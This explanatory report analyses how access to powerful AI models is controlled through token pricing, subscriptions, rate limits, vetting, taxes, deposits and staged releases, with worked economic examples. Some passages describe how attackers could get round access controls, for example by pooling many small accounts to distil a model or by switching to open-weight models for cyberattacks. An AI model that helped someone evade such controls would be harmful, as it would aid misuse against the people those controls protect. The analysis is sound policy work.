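# Controlling access to powerful AI systems through pricing, rationing and intermediaries

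## What is being controlled and why access is scarce

Access to a powerful AI system means being able to send it a question, a document or a task and get a result back. The firms that build the most capable systems mostly keep the trained models on computers they own or rent, and outsiders use them over the internet under set conditions. The firms charge for access and usually cap use. They may also check who the customer is, and occasionally a government has to approve the access. An access regime is the set of prices, limits, checks and approvals that determines who can use a system and for what.

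Two customers can get quite different access to the same AI model. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, sells one underlying model as two products, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, according to its product page, *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Fable is on general sale, with safeguards that block or weaken its help in risky areas such as cybersecurity and biology. Mythos is available only to organisations that Anthropic has vetted.

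Customers' software reaches a hosted model through an application programming interface (API), which carries requests to the provider's computers and returns the answers. Providers bill for this traffic by the token, a small unit of text that is often a word or part of one. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's product page lists starting rates of $8 for a million tokens of input and $40 for a million tokens of output. At those rates, a request that sends 25,000 tokens of program code and gets 1,000 tokens back costs 24 cents, 20 for the input and 4 for the output.

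### The chain behind one request

Suppose a security engineer at a bank wants a model to search the bank's payment software for flaws. Whether she gets an answer depends on decisions by half a dozen firms, most of which she has never dealt with.

The AI supply chain begins with chips. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), the specialised processors that run AI models, provide more than two-thirds of the world's AI computing power, according to Hindustan Times' *The AI rush is hitting a bottleneck*. Most of the capacity to make the most advanced chips is in Taiwan, chiefly at one company, TSMC. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that Anthropic's share prospectus lists this concentration as a risk. With so few suppliers, a seller can set the price and choose whose order to fill first. Buyers willing to pay may still have to wait. Rediff's *GPU Shortage Puts India's AI Startups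 In A Bind* (2026) quotes a co-founder of the payments company Juspay, who wished he could spend more on GPUs and had been promised delivery in three to six months. Governments can also block access, as the United States does when it restricts Chinese firms' access to advanced chips.

Chips need a building, power and cooling. Data centre owners provide these and rent the chips out by the hour or on long contracts. Late in 2025 CoreWeave, an AI cloud company, raised prices by more than 20% and began asking smaller customers to commit for at least three years instead of one, according to *AI Is Using So Much Energy That Computing Firepower Is Running Out*, a Wall Street Journal article from April 2026 reprinted by Hindustan Times.

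The developer of a model often rents computing capacity in these buildings. *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, notes that some developers mainly use capacity rented from other companies. In October 2026 Anthropic was struggling to get enough capacity from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to *Anthropic Faces Cloud Capacity Challenges As AI Spending Soars* (2026). Although the developer faces shortages like other customers, it has more ways to control its own customers' access than anyone else in the chain. It sets the token price, caps use, checks accounts, screens the content of each request and can close the account afterwards. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic supports this screening by keeping all traffic to its Mythos-class models for 30 days by default and searching it for patterns of attack.

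A customer such as a bank may buy access through an intermediary instead of from the developer. Large cloud companies offer OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through their own APIs, and a software firm may build a coding tool on one of those APIs. Each intermediary can add its own markup, usage limits and checks. Employers can also cap what their engineers spend. Apple reportedly lets some of its software engineers spend up to $300 a day on tokens.

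Each of these firms knows different things about who is using a system and for what. A chip maker never sees the engineer's request. A data-centre owner usually knows little more than which company rents the machines. The developer can read the request but may not know who wrote it if it came through a reseller. The reseller knows its customer but may be unable to judge the request. Anyone who wants to restrict access by person or purpose has to rely on the information available at one point in the chain.

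### Scarcity and danger

Some restrictions exist because computing power is limited, and others because of what a user might do with the model. These two reasons are largely unrelated.

The computing power a request uses depends heavily on its length. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) models the process in two stages. The chips first process the whole input at once and store intermediate results in memory. They then generate the answer one token at a time, rereading the model's parameters and the stored results for every token. Epoch AI estimated how much the world's 3.4 million newest-generation Nvidia chips at the end of 2025 could produce if they all ran one large model. They could generate about 20 billion output tokens per second with inputs of 8,000 tokens, but only 500 million, a fortieth as much, with inputs of 128,000 tokens. Long inputs are typical of agents, which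 are systems that work through a task on their own over many steps, so the shift from chatting to agents has used up capacity far faster than the number of users has grown.

Epoch AI estimated that capacity was growing about 3.4 times a year and demand about 10 times. It called both estimates highly uncertain. The demand figure is the less certain of the two because it relies on token totals from Google and others, which don't show how large the models are. In a later estimate, *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li found that faster growth in capacity for agent work in particular. If demand does grow tenfold a year, it would still grow about twice as fast as that.

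Customers experience the shortage as usage limits and discontinued products. In March 2026 Anthropic began limiting how many tokens users could consume during peak hours on weekdays, and OpenAI scrapped its video app Sora partly to free up computing power. The Russian outlet CNews reported in *DeepSeek не хватает мощностей* (2026) that in November the Chinese developer DeepSeek put a daily cap on its chat service, cut the length of a single input to about 40,000 characters and stopped reopening conversations that had been idle for more than a week. A survey that month by the research firm Futurum, relayed by the analyst Nick Patience, found that limits had slowed or blocked work at 62% of companies using Claude in the previous 30 days, compared with 37% for ChatGPT and 32% for Gemini.

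Not everyone expects the scarcity to last. In *Ways to think about token pricing*, the technology analyst Benedict Evans argued that it is temporary, because a trillion dollars or more of data-centre spending is coming and the crunch of early 2026 came from sudden success in one use, software development. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has warned that several chipmakers may be counting on the same orders, though Fakti.bg's *OpenAI chief cools chipmakers' inflated expectations* reports that he also acknowledged supply still lags behind current demand. Evans may well be right about the long run, but DeepSeek's caps and the Futurum survey suggest that access was still scarce four months after he wrote in July.

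Danger is a separate reason to limit access, as the bank engineer's request shows. Finding a flaw in software takes the same work whether the person means to repair it or exploit it. Technologies with this property are known as dual-use. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reported that when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in spring 2026, it described the model as "strikingly capable" of identifying and exploiting vulnerabilities in existing code. Anthropic gave access first to a limited group of security partners and infrastructure operators. Attackers were already using weaker models. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the London defence think tank RUSI, cites a case from late 2025 in which, by Anthropic's account, a Chinese state-sponsored group automated most of an operation against about thirty targets, using a commercially available model and some custom software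 around it.

An attacker with the bank's code could send exactly the same request as the engineer. The two cases differ in who owns the software and what happens next, and neither fact is in the text. A developer that looks only at the text must either refuse the whole topic, which is roughly what Fable does, or answer everyone. To tell the two cases apart, it has to find out about the person, which is the Mythos approach.

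The two reasons call for different restrictions. A shortage calls for limits on volume, such as DeepSeek's daily cap, which applies equally to all users whatever their purpose and would be unnecessary if the company had enough chips. Vetting for Mythos would still serve a purpose however many data centres were built, because even a single answer can be dangerous.

A developer may still act for both reasons at once. A cap on queries saves capacity and also slows distillation, in which someone trains a copycat model on the original's answers. Releasing a model only to a small vetted group keeps a dangerous ability out of most hands and requires far fewer chips than a public launch. Commercial motives also play a part, and some people took the restricted release of Mythos for a publicity stunt. Outsiders often can't tell how much each reason mattered. It may be more useful to ask what would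 have to change for the restriction to end.

### Structured access

Most of today's restrictions on dangerous uses are based on an idea called structured access, which can be traced fairly clearly to Toby Shevlane's *Structured Access* (2022). Shevlane proposed that developers offer controlled, arm's-length interaction with a model instead of publishing it. He compares this to laboratories that print DNA to order, which sell a useful service but screen the orders because someone could ask for part of a bioweapon.

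According to Shevlane, a developer must restrict how people use the system and stop them from removing the restrictions. He calls the restrictions "use controls". Some are built into the software, such as a filter that catches certain outputs. Others are procedural. For example, a developer that does not want its model making medical diagnoses could remove medical text from the training data, or vet customers and turn away those who plan to use it for diagnosis. To protect these restrictions, the developer needs what Shevlane calls "modification and reproduction controls", which keep a user from altering the model or building another one without the safeguards. Without them, use controls protect very little, since the people they are meant to stop have the most reason to remove them.

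Shevlane argues that a model is both information and a tool, and that developers can't control its use by publishing some details and withholding the risky ones. Users will either know too little to run the model or know enough to use it however they like. His example is DialoGPT, a Microsoft chatbot whose outputs were often offensive. The researchers published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text, so users couldn't run it unless they found a substitute online, after which they could use it without restriction. Hosting a model lets developers offer the tool without releasing the information. OpenAI hosted GPT-3, its 2020 language model, and could therefore allow some uses, ban others such as spam, and judge others case by case.

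### Hosted and open-weight models

A developer's control over access depends on who holds the model's weights, the numerical parameters learned in training. Anyone with the weights file and suitable hardware can run the model. Users of a hosted model never hold the file, so they cannot alter it. The developer can also watch for misuse, change its rules and withdraw an ability that turns out to be harmful. In *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, Shevlane connects this last point to the Collingridge dilemma, the theory that a technology's effects are already irreversible by the time they are plain.

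These controls all fail for an open-weight model, which is one whose weights anyone can download. A user can retrain the model to remove the safeguard, and nobody keeps a record of the requests. The developer cannot recall the weights, and recipients can pass them on. Shevlane lists technical defences, such as encrypting the weights or making a model break when someone tries to retrain it, but describes protecting software on a user's own machine as an uphill struggle.

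*Patience on AI* (Patience, 2026) describes how, in October 2026, Meta released a closed model, Muse Wonder, and within a few days published the weights of another, Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion parameters and runs on two desktop computers. Meta can raise the price of Muse Wonder or close a customer's account, but it can't use either measure to restrict someone who has downloaded Muse Spark Open.

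Users who download an open model no longer depend on its developer for access, but they still need scarce GPUs from chip makers or data centres. Juspay does about 95% of its AI-assisted coding with open models on GPUs it controls, so its bill does not rise with every token, but it faces a wait of months for more GPUs.

Shevlane acknowledges a political drawback of hosting, which is that companies that profit from selling access decide who may do what. He replies that governments or independent bodies could set the rules. He adds that open release spreads power less than people assume, because it lets each user use the technology but gives them no say over how others use it. His point about open release seems sound but limited. His hope for outside rule-setting has been only partly met four years later. According to RUSI's commentary, the European Union has a published legal basis for examining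 models, but developers still set their tiers ad hoc. The commentary also raises the question of what recourse people have when those tiers exclude them.

### Four levers and three questions

There are four kinds of control along the chain. Pricing limits access to those who pay, and quantity limits cap how much each customer gets. Eligibility depends on who the customer is, and approval on the consent of an authority, usually a government. All four can apply to one model. Anthropic charges for Mythos by the token, has limited capacity to serve it, and vets its customers. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Secretary ordered the company to suspend access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for all foreign nationals, but the government later lifted the order.

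The questions to ask of each lever are whom it admits, whom it wrongly excludes and how hard it is to get around. A lever that admits both the bank engineer and her imagined attacker may allocate scarce capacity well, but it does not reduce the danger from the attacker.

Wrongful exclusion is easy to overlook because people who never get access leave little trace. When Fable 5 came out, an Anthropic executive told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" and that the safeguards would divert some legitimate scientific and security work to an older model (*Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026). The June order led to many more people being wrongly excluded. It targeted foreign nationals, but Anthropic was unsure how to comply and cut off every customer.

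Getting round a restriction may take money, time, skill or a willingness to risk getting caught, but no restriction is impossible to get round. How difficult it needs to be depends on what the attacker stands to gain and what else is available. An attacker who can do the job with a model that is free to download has no reason to get past the restrictions on another. RUSI reports that some open-weight models are closing in on the frontier in tests of hacking ability, though closed models kept an advantage in the hardest kind of reasoning about how to exploit a flaw.

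## How prices allocate access, and why they screen out misuse poorly

Pricing is the first limit on access that most customers encounter, and for many it is the only one. API customers pay by the token, while people who use a chat or coding product usually pay a flat monthly fee.

### What developers charge

Prices at the top of the market are fairly close together. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* and OpenAI's *Flagship models* list identical standard rates for the companies' best models on general sale. Google charges half as much for Gemini 4 Argon, and a promotion cut that to a quarter until 30 November, according to Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform*.

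| Dollars per million tokens | Input | Output | Cached input | Faster service (input / output) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 8 | 40 | 0.20 | 16 / 80 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 8 | 40 | 0.40 | 16 / 80 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2 | 10 | 0.10 | 4 / 20 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4 | 20 | 0.20 | 7.20 / 36 |

The cached rate matters a great deal for agents because they send the same files and notes back to the model at every step. The provider charges far less to reread text it has already processed and stored.

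Customers pay less if they can wait and more if they are in a hurry. OpenAI halves its rates for batch jobs, which customers submit in bulk and collect later, and takes 30% off background requests that can wait two hours and 40% off those that can wait eight. Its Fast mode costs double, and its Ultrafast service costs three times the standard rate until the end of February 2027 and six times after that.

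With a menu like this, customers sort themselves by urgency, so OpenAI doesn't have to ask how soon they need results. A bank that scans its code overnight takes the batch rate, and a trading firm that needs an answer in seconds pays for speed. When computing power is short, moving work that can wait into quiet hours lets the same chips serve more people.

Prices sort people by what they are willing to pay, though, which depends on how much money they have as well as how much they need the answer. Developers soften this a little with discounts, such as the one Anthropic offers eligible nonprofits on its plans for organisations, according to its *What is the Max plan?* Cheap models help more. On OpenAI's September price list, GPT-6 Luna cost a hundredth as much as GPT-6 Astra, so someone who couldn't afford the best model could still afford a cheaper one.

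### The subscription gap

Anthropic sells three paid plans to individuals: Pro at $20 a month, Max at $100 and Ultra at $200, according to Infobae's *Anthropic cambia el nombre de sus planes Claude Max 5x y 20x* (2026). Max gives five times Pro's weekly usage and Ultra ten times, so a unit of weekly usage costs the same on every paid plan. Max and Ultra customers also get priority at busy times and can spend up to half their weekly allowance on Fable, according to Anthropic's plan table. Pro customers must buy Fable separately with pay-as-you-go credits, and free users can't get it.

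A subscriber who uses the whole allowance pays far less than the same tokens would cost through the API. In June 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis bought every paid plan from OpenAI and Anthropic and ran long coding tasks on each until it hit the weekly cap. Tom's Guide's *The math doesn't work* reports that a $200 Claude plan yielded about $8,000 of use a month at API prices, or 40 times the fee, and a $200 ChatGPT plan yielded about $14,000, or 70 times the fee.

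Few subscribers get near those ceilings. In *I think Anthropic and OpenAI have found product-market fit*, the programmer Simon Willison calls himself a moderately heavy user. Over 30 days he used $1,200 worth of tokens on a $100 Anthropic plan and $980 worth on a $100 OpenAI plan, or about 11 times what he paid in total.

These multiples compare two retail prices, so they overstate the developers' losses. SemiAnalysis also estimated that subscribers on the top plans start to cost more than their fee once they use about 5.7% of their allowance at OpenAI, or 10% at Anthropic. Both equal roughly $800 of use at API prices, which implies that serving a token costs about a quarter of its list price. On that estimate, a fully used Claude plan would cost Anthropic about $2,000 a month to serve. Light users cover the difference, and Tom's Guide suggests that the developers accept the losses on heavy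 users because cheap plans build habits and market share.

The fee determines who gets access, but subscribers pay nothing for another request until they reach the cap, which limits how much they use. The gap also gives people a reason to buy subscriptions and resell the usage they don't need, which is one source of the unauthorised market.

Anthropic has already narrowed the gap for its most expensive models. A promotion that let subscribers spend up to half their weekly limit on Fable 5 at no extra cost ended on 19 July, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable models on your plan*. Since then, Pro customers have paid for Fable by use. But Anthropic has widened the gap for Max and Ultra, which now come with monthly API credits of $100 and $200 respectively. The credits equal the price of each plan, so a developer who spends them all in effect gets the subscription for free.

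### When an attacker will pay

Suppose someone wants to use a model to break into a company's systems. They will go ahead if they expect to come out ahead, which means that

sB − pq − c > 0

Here, s is the chance that the attack succeeds, and B is what the attacker gains if it does. The price per million tokens is p, and the attack needs q million tokens. Everything else goes into c, including the attacker's time, other tools, and the risk of getting caught.

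Suppose an attack needs 200 million tokens and has an expected gain (sB) of $50,000 and other costs of $5,000. The attacker can spend up to $45,000 on tokens before the attack becomes unprofitable, so the deterring price is $45,000 / 200, or $225 per million tokens.

The bank's security engineer needs the same 200 million tokens to find the same flaw and fix it. If the fix is worth $10,000 to the bank, she gives up once the price passes $50 per million tokens. At prices between $50 and $225 per million, the attacker still buys access after the defender has stopped.

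The attacker does not necessarily value the work more than the defender does. A large bank that could lose millions in a breach might pay far more than $225 to prevent one. But many defenders get only a small part of the benefit of their work. A volunteer who maintains a free software library used by thousands of companies may earn nothing from fixing a flaw, while an attacker who exploits it can collect from all of them. Whether users stay depends on their gain per token, which has no fixed connection with harm.

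Better models make price a weaker deterrent. If a new model does the same job with half the tokens, the price needed to deter misuse doubles to $450, even before counting the general fall in prices over time.

Attackers can also switch to another model. Suppose a free open-weight model would give our attacker half the chance of success, for an expected gain of $25,000, with $1,000 of rented computing and the same $5,000 of other costs. The attacker would expect to net $19,000 that way, compared with $45,000 minus 200p from the hosted model, and so would leave the hosted model once the price passes $130. The hosted developer would see the misuse disappear from its logs, but the attack would still go ahead. The price would have done some good by making the attack less likely to succeed. A defender can also switch to the open model and accept worse results.

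Pricing does deter misuse that takes a lot of text and earns little from each piece. A scam message that takes 2,000 tokens to write and brings in a tenth of a cent on average earns 50 cents per million tokens. It would lose money on GPT-6.2 Astra, where output costs $40 per million tokens, and only break even on GPT-6 Luna at September's output price. Pricing is therefore suited to deterring spam and crude mass fraud, but not a carefully chosen break-in.

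### How far real prices are from deterring anyone

The $225 figure is per million tokens of all kinds, so it should be compared with a blended list price. Most of the tokens an agent uses are text it has already sent. Suppose that of the 200 million tokens, 180 million are cached input, 15 million are new input that the provider stores for reuse, and 5 million are output. On GPT-6.2 Astra, the cached input costs $72, the new input $150 (OpenAI charges $10 per million when it stores the text for 30 minutes) and the output $200. The total is $422, or $2.11 per million tokens.

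A price high enough to deter the attacker would be more than 100 times that. The attacker in the example would spend less than 1% of the expected gain on tokens, and doubling every price would add only another $422. Even if all 200 million tokens were output, the most expensive kind, the bill would be $8,000 at standard rates, and both the attacker and the defender would still pay it. The only listed rates that would stop the attacker are six times the standard ones. They are $300 per million output tokens for the older GPT-6 Astra and, from March 2027, $240 for GPT-6.2 Astra on Ultrafast, but an attacker who can wait a few hours has no reason to pay either rate.

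Actual bills for agent work are in the same range. Willison's coding agents used $2,180 worth of tokens in a month, at API prices. A difficult attack might need many more attempts than ordinary coding, but both involve reading code, running tools and trying again after a failure. If an attack used as many tokens as his month did, prices would have to rise about twentyfold for it to cost this attacker $45,000. A flat plan lowers the cost further. At the ratio SemiAnalysis found, tokens worth $422 would take up about $6 of a $200 ChatGPT plan used to its limit.

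The developers' price lists suggest that they don't rely on price to prevent misuse. Mythos 5.2 costs the same per token as Fable 5.2, despite the vetting. Google Cloud lists "Cyber Permissive" versions of Gemini 4 Argon and Carbon at the same standard price as the ordinary ones, though it left them out of the autumn promotion. OpenAI charges more for GPT-6 Cyber, at $20 and $100 per million tokens, but the job in the example would still cost only about $1,200. OpenAI restricts access to that model through its trusted-access programme, which customers have to join before they can buy the model.

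### Why a uniform surcharge comes out small

A government could still add a surcharge to every token to cover the harm that some users cause. Economists call this a corrective tax, or a Pigouvian tax after Arthur Pigou. In the simplest case, where every token causes the same harm, the right tax per token equals that harm. Buyers then pay for the harm as well as the service, and the market reaches the efficient level of use.

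AI users don't all cause the same harm, and the seller often can't tell them apart. The economist Peter Diamond (1973), in *Consumption Externalities and Imperfect Corrective Pricing*, worked out what to do when one price has to cover people who cause different amounts of harm. He was writing about congested facilities such as roads. If people's demand depends only on price, the best surcharge is

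t = Σ hᵢqᵢ′ / Σ qᵢ′

where hᵢ is the harm per unit from group i, and qᵢ′ is how much that group's use changes when the price changes. The surcharge is an average of the harms, with each group weighted by how strongly it responds to price.

The formula comes from weighing the effects of a small increase in the surcharge. When the surcharge rises slightly, groups tend to buy a bit less. Each unit they give up was worth about t more to the buyer than it cost to supply, so society loses about t but avoids the harm h that the unit would have caused. The surcharge is right when the total loss from one more small increase equals the total harm avoided. A group that doesn't cut back affects neither total, however dangerous it is.

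Suppose customers use 100 billion tokens a day and that 1% of this use is harmful, causing $1,000 of damage per million tokens. The damage comes to $1 million a day. If each extra dollar per million tokens makes everyone cut back by 1% of their original use, legitimate users drop 990 million tokens and attackers 10 million. The best surcharge is then

t = (0 × 990 + 1,000 × 10) / (990 + 10) = $10 per million tokens.

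A $10 surcharge prevents $100,000 of damage a day but costs about $50,000 in useful work that people no longer do, so society's net gain is about $50,000.

If attackers respond only a tenth as strongly, dropping 1 million tokens for each extra dollar, the formula gives a surcharge of 1,000 / 991, or about $1.01. The best surcharge has fallen by nine-tenths, even though the attacks are just as damaging as before. The net gain is now about $500 a day, out of $1 million of damage. If a government charged $10 anyway, because that is the average harm per million tokens, it would prevent $10,000 of damage and destroy nearly $50,000 of useful work.

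The attacker in the earlier example is a more extreme case, buying 200 million tokens at any price below $225. Price changes below that level don't affect how much the attacker buys, so the best surcharge is zero. Real attackers vary, and at any price some are close to giving up, so the best surcharge for a whole market is more likely to be small than exactly zero.

Diamond's result gets less favourable when people also care about congestion. He found that the price should be lower if the most harmful users are insensitive to price but sensitive to crowding. For example, a road toll that deters careful drivers leaves more room for reckless ones. Struyven (2012) notes in *Consumption externalities and Imperfect Competitive Pricing*, a summary for MIT students, that the best surcharge can even be zero or negative. Something similar could happen with AI while capacity is scarce. If higher prices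 drove out ordinary users and the service got faster, an attacker who cares more about speed than price might use it more. Whether attackers care that much about speed is an open question.

All of this depends on the seller charging everyone the same price. If the seller could tell the groups apart, it could charge each one for the harm it causes, or refuse to serve the attackers.

### Taxes on tokens and computing power

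Most people who propose taxing AI have jobs and public revenue in mind. A House bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs (Fortune, 2026). Irwin (2026) argues in *Position* that token taxes can reduce AI's economic risks. Others would tax the computing behind the tokens. Senator Elizabeth Warren called for a tax on the energy that AI data centres use (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, *Warren for TIME*, 2026). Virginia's lawmakers have approved what appears to be the first American tax tied directly to data-centre electricity (Faivre and Cen, *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

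These taxes are mostly not meant to reduce misuse, so it would be unfair to reject them for failing to do so. But Faivre and Cen do include cyberattacks among the harms that AI developers impose on other people, and pricing harmful activity is one of their three reasons to tax AI. As a way to reduce misuse, a token tax has the problem Diamond described. A tax of $1 per million tokens would cost an attacker $200 when the attacker expects to make $45,000.

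The number of tokens someone uses is also a poor guide to what they are doing with them. Replying to the investor Mark Cuban's proposal for a token tax, David Friedman objected that a million tokens might produce spam or valuable legal analysis, according to a summary in The AI Daily Brief. Providers also divide text into tokens differently, and the same content takes two to three times as many tokens in Mandarin as in English, and 10 to 15 times as many in some less common languages. Under a flat tax, a harmless user writing in one language could therefore pay several times as much as an attacker writing in another.

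A tax on computing power avoids the language problem and can also reach people who run open-weight models on rented machines. But it would barely change the attacker's costs. If serving a token costs about a quarter of its list price, a tax that made computing 50% more expensive would add about 12% to API prices once developers passed it on. The $422 job would then cost about $475. Faivre and Cen also warn that companies may move their computing to places with lower taxes.

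Some economists would rather tax profits than an input to business. A supporter of a token tax quoted by TaxProf Blog answers that its revenue grows as AI use and unemployment grow, which ties the money to the problem. That is a reasonable argument about jobs, but it has no bearing on misuse. Faivre and Cen address a more relevant objection, that companies will treat the tax as a fee and carry on. They call this both a strength and a weakness, since a tax puts a price on an activity that a government may not want to ban. They add that the tax still raises money, which could pay for oversight.

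The better argument for these taxes is that they raise revenue. In the earlier example, even the $1.01 surcharge would raise about $100,000 a day, while its direct safety gain would be about $500. A government that spent the money on checking users and investigating attacks could well prevent more harm than the surcharge itself does. It would have to commit the money to that purpose, though, and Faivre and Cen note that tax revenue can go to unrelated spending unless the law prevents it.

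### Deposits and insurance

A deposit makes the cost depend on what the customer does. The customer puts down a sum D before using the model and loses it if the provider catches them misusing it. If the chance of getting caught is f, the attacker goes ahead only if

sB − pq − c − fD > 0

With tokens at $422, the attacker in the example expects to make about $44,600. If the provider catches half of all attackers and keeps their deposits, a deposit of about $90,000 removes the expected profit. Honest customers get their money back, so they pay much less than the full deposit. The bank's engineer loses $750 in interest if the provider holds her deposit for a month, at 10% a year. If the provider also wrongly keeps 1% of honest customers' deposits, she loses another $900 on average. Her work is worth $10,000, so she remains a customer.

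The result depends almost entirely on how often the provider catches attackers. If it catches one in twenty, the deposit has to be about $900,000. Interest and mistaken forfeits then cost the engineer about $16,500, and she leaves. Even the smaller deposit would exclude a student or volunteer who doesn't have $90,000. A bank or an employer might guarantee the deposit for a fee, but it would first want to know whom it was backing.

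Mandatory insurance could in principle solve Diamond's problem by charging each customer according to risk, but the insurer would have to recognise the risky customers, and attackers won't identify themselves. Suppose one customer in 1,000 causes $1 million of damage and the insurer can't tell which. To cover the damage, it charges everyone a premium of $1,000. An attacker who expects to make $45,000 will still pay, while a hobbyist whose project is worth $500 will give up.

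The case for insurance is stronger if the developer has to buy it. An insurer could charge less to a developer that vets its customers and monitors use, which would give the developer a financial reason to do both. But the premium would be hard to set. Faivre and Cen point out that the expected harm from AI-enabled cyberattacks is uncertain before any misuse occurs, because it is hard to forecast which abilities attackers will exploit. A premium set too low would reward weak safeguards, and one set too high would raise the token price for every customer.

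## Quotas, rate limits and queues

When customers want more computing power at the listed price than a developer has, the developer must turn some of them away, make them wait, or raise the price until enough of them give up. AI companies mostly ration, dividing the supply by quota, queue, lottery or merit instead of by price alone.

### Rationing in practice

The most common form of rationing is a rate limit, which caps how much a customer can use in a given time. According to Anthropic's *Rate limits*, the company places each organisation in a usage tier based on its history and account standing. New customers may start below the standard tiers until they have built up a record.

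| Anthropic tier | Maximum spend per month | Fable 5.2 input tokens per minute | Fable 5.2 output tokens per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $500 | 500,000 | 100,000 |
| Build | $1,000 | 1,500,000 | 300,000 |
| Scale | $200,000 | 4,000,000 | 800,000 |

A Start customer who used Fable 5.2 at the full per-minute limits, without reusing any stored text, would spend $8 a minute and reach the monthly cap in just over an hour. The per-minute limits therefore do little to restrain total use, which the monthly cap limits. They mainly stop one customer from crowding out others at busy times. Stored input doesn't count towards the per-minute limits, so a customer who reuses 80% of its input can send five times as much. Larger customers negotiate their own limits.

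OpenAI moves customers up a tier automatically as they buy more credit, according to its *Rate limits*. The thresholds are low. Respan's *OpenAI API rate limits* lists a monthly limit of $500 for customers who have bought $5 of credit in total, $5,000 for $100, and $200,000 for $500. Google limits spending in any ten-minute period to $10, $50 or $200, depending on the tier, and sets tighter limits for preview models than for finished ones.

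Limits have loosened as capacity has grown. Willison (2025) noted in September that Anthropic's top tier allowed 2 million input tokens and 400,000 output tokens a minute. Customers on the Start tier now get the same limits for Claude Opus 5.5, but only a quarter of those limits for Fable 5.2.

People on flat monthly plans have weekly allowances. Anthropic's peak-hour limits restrict use at the busiest times, and DeepSeek's daily cap restricts the heaviest users. Developers have also used waitlists. OpenAI kept one for GPT-3 from June 2020 until November 2021, when it said progress on safety had allowed it to end the waitlist.

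A staged release is a queue in which the developer chooses who goes first. In 2019, OpenAI released GPT-2 in four sizes between February and November, starting with the smallest, while watching for misuse. Anthropic similarly released Mythos Preview to security partners before it put Fable on general sale. The delay gives defenders time to repair flaws before attackers get a comparable tool, but it does little good if defenders don't use that time.

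Governments ration computing power too. The US Department of Energy's INCITE programme awards up to 60% of the time on its leading supercomputers at two national laboratories through a yearly peer-reviewed competition. Peer review can favour valuable projects that lack money, but it takes months, which is too slow for someone responding to a break-in. India's government has instead subsidised up to 40% of the cost of rented GPUs for eligible start-ups, researchers and students. Both programmes provide machine time, so recipients still need a model to run.

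### What a volume cap can stop

A cap works best against misuse that needs a great many requests. The clearest case is distillation, in which someone copies a model by training another on its answers. Suppose the copier wants 500,000 answers of 2,000 tokens each, or a billion output tokens. At Fable 5.2's price, these cost $40,000, excluding input. A Start account can buy at most 12.5 million output tokens a month, so the copier needs 80 accounts for a month or one account for almost seven years.

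A Scale account could produce the same billion tokens in 21 hours, using a fifth of its monthly allowance. The cap is therefore only as effective as the rule for moving up a tier, and a well-funded copier will qualify if the rule only requires spending money. The copier can also pool many small accounts, though the developer can look for dozens of new accounts sending similar requests.

A monthly spending limit would also slow mass scanning for software flaws. At the blended price of $2.11 per million tokens from the earlier example, scanning 10,000 projects at 2 million tokens each would cost $42,200. A customer with a $500 monthly limit could scan about 118 of them a month.

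The cap does not stop a job that fits under it. The break-in described earlier needs 200 million tokens, which cost $422 on GPT-6.2 Astra. That is within the $500 a month that OpenAI allows someone who has bought $5 of credit. On Anthropic's Start tier, the per-minute limits would stretch the same job on Fable 5.2 to about 50 minutes. A cap low enough to prevent the break-in would also stop the bank's security engineer, whose work takes just as many tokens. Some misuse needs far fewer tokens. If a single answer of a few thousand tokens supplies the missing step in making a weapon, any cap that allows an ordinary conversation will also allow that answer.

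### Who gets served

Economists have long argued about whether prices or rationing is better at getting a scarce good to the people who need it most. Some say prices are, because those who want the good most will pay the most for it, while others say prices favor people with more money. In *Is the price system or rationing more effective in getting a commodity*, Martin Weitzman (1977) built a small model that shows when each side is right.

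In the model each person buys

x = A − Bλp + ε

where x is the amount bought, p is the price, and A and B are constants. Need is ε, which is positive for people who need more than average and negative for those who need less. The value of an extra dollar to the person is λ, which is higher for people with less money. Across everyone, ε averages 0 and λ averages 1, and the two are unrelated.

If x̄ is the average amount available per person, the ideal share is x̄ + ε, or what each person would buy if everyone had the same income. Weitzman scores each system by the average squared gap between what people get and that ideal. An equal ration gives everyone x̄, so the gap is ε and the score is the variance of needs, V(ε). At the price p̂ that clears the market, each person gets x̄ + ε − Bp̂(λ − 1). Need now counts in full, but money pulls the result off target, and the score is B²p̂²V(λ). The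 advantage of the price over the ration is the difference,

V(ε) − B²p̂²V(λ)

Rationing does better than prices when incomes, converted into units of the good, vary more than needs do, and worse when they vary less.

Take four users who share 40 million tokens a day. The bank's engineer and an advertising agency have plenty of money (λ = 0.5), while a volunteer who maintains a software library and a student have little (λ = 1.5). The engineer and the volunteer need more tokens than average (ε = 3 million), and the agency and the student need fewer (ε = −3 million). With A = 18 and B = 1, the market clears at $8 per million tokens.

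| Millions of tokens a day | Price | Equal ration | Vetted ration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank's engineer | 17 | 10 | 13 |
| Volunteer maintainer | 9 | 10 | 13 |
| Advertising agency | 11 | 10 | 7 |
| Student | 3 | 10 | 7 |
| Average squared gap | 16 | 9 | 0 |

The price gives the agency more than the volunteer, who needs almost twice as much. The equal ration does better overall, although it gives the student more than she needs and the engineer too little. If incomes were closer together, with λ at 0.75 and 1.25, the price would give the four users 15, 11, 9 and 5 million tokens. Its score would drop to 4, which is better than the ration's.

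The answer also depends on scarcity, because a higher clearing price makes differences in income matter more. With the original incomes, pricing and equal rationing do equally well if supply rises to 48 million tokens and the price falls to $6. With more supply than that, pricing does better. So on Weitzman's criterion, the case for rationing AI is strongest during a shortage and weakens as capacity catches up with demand.

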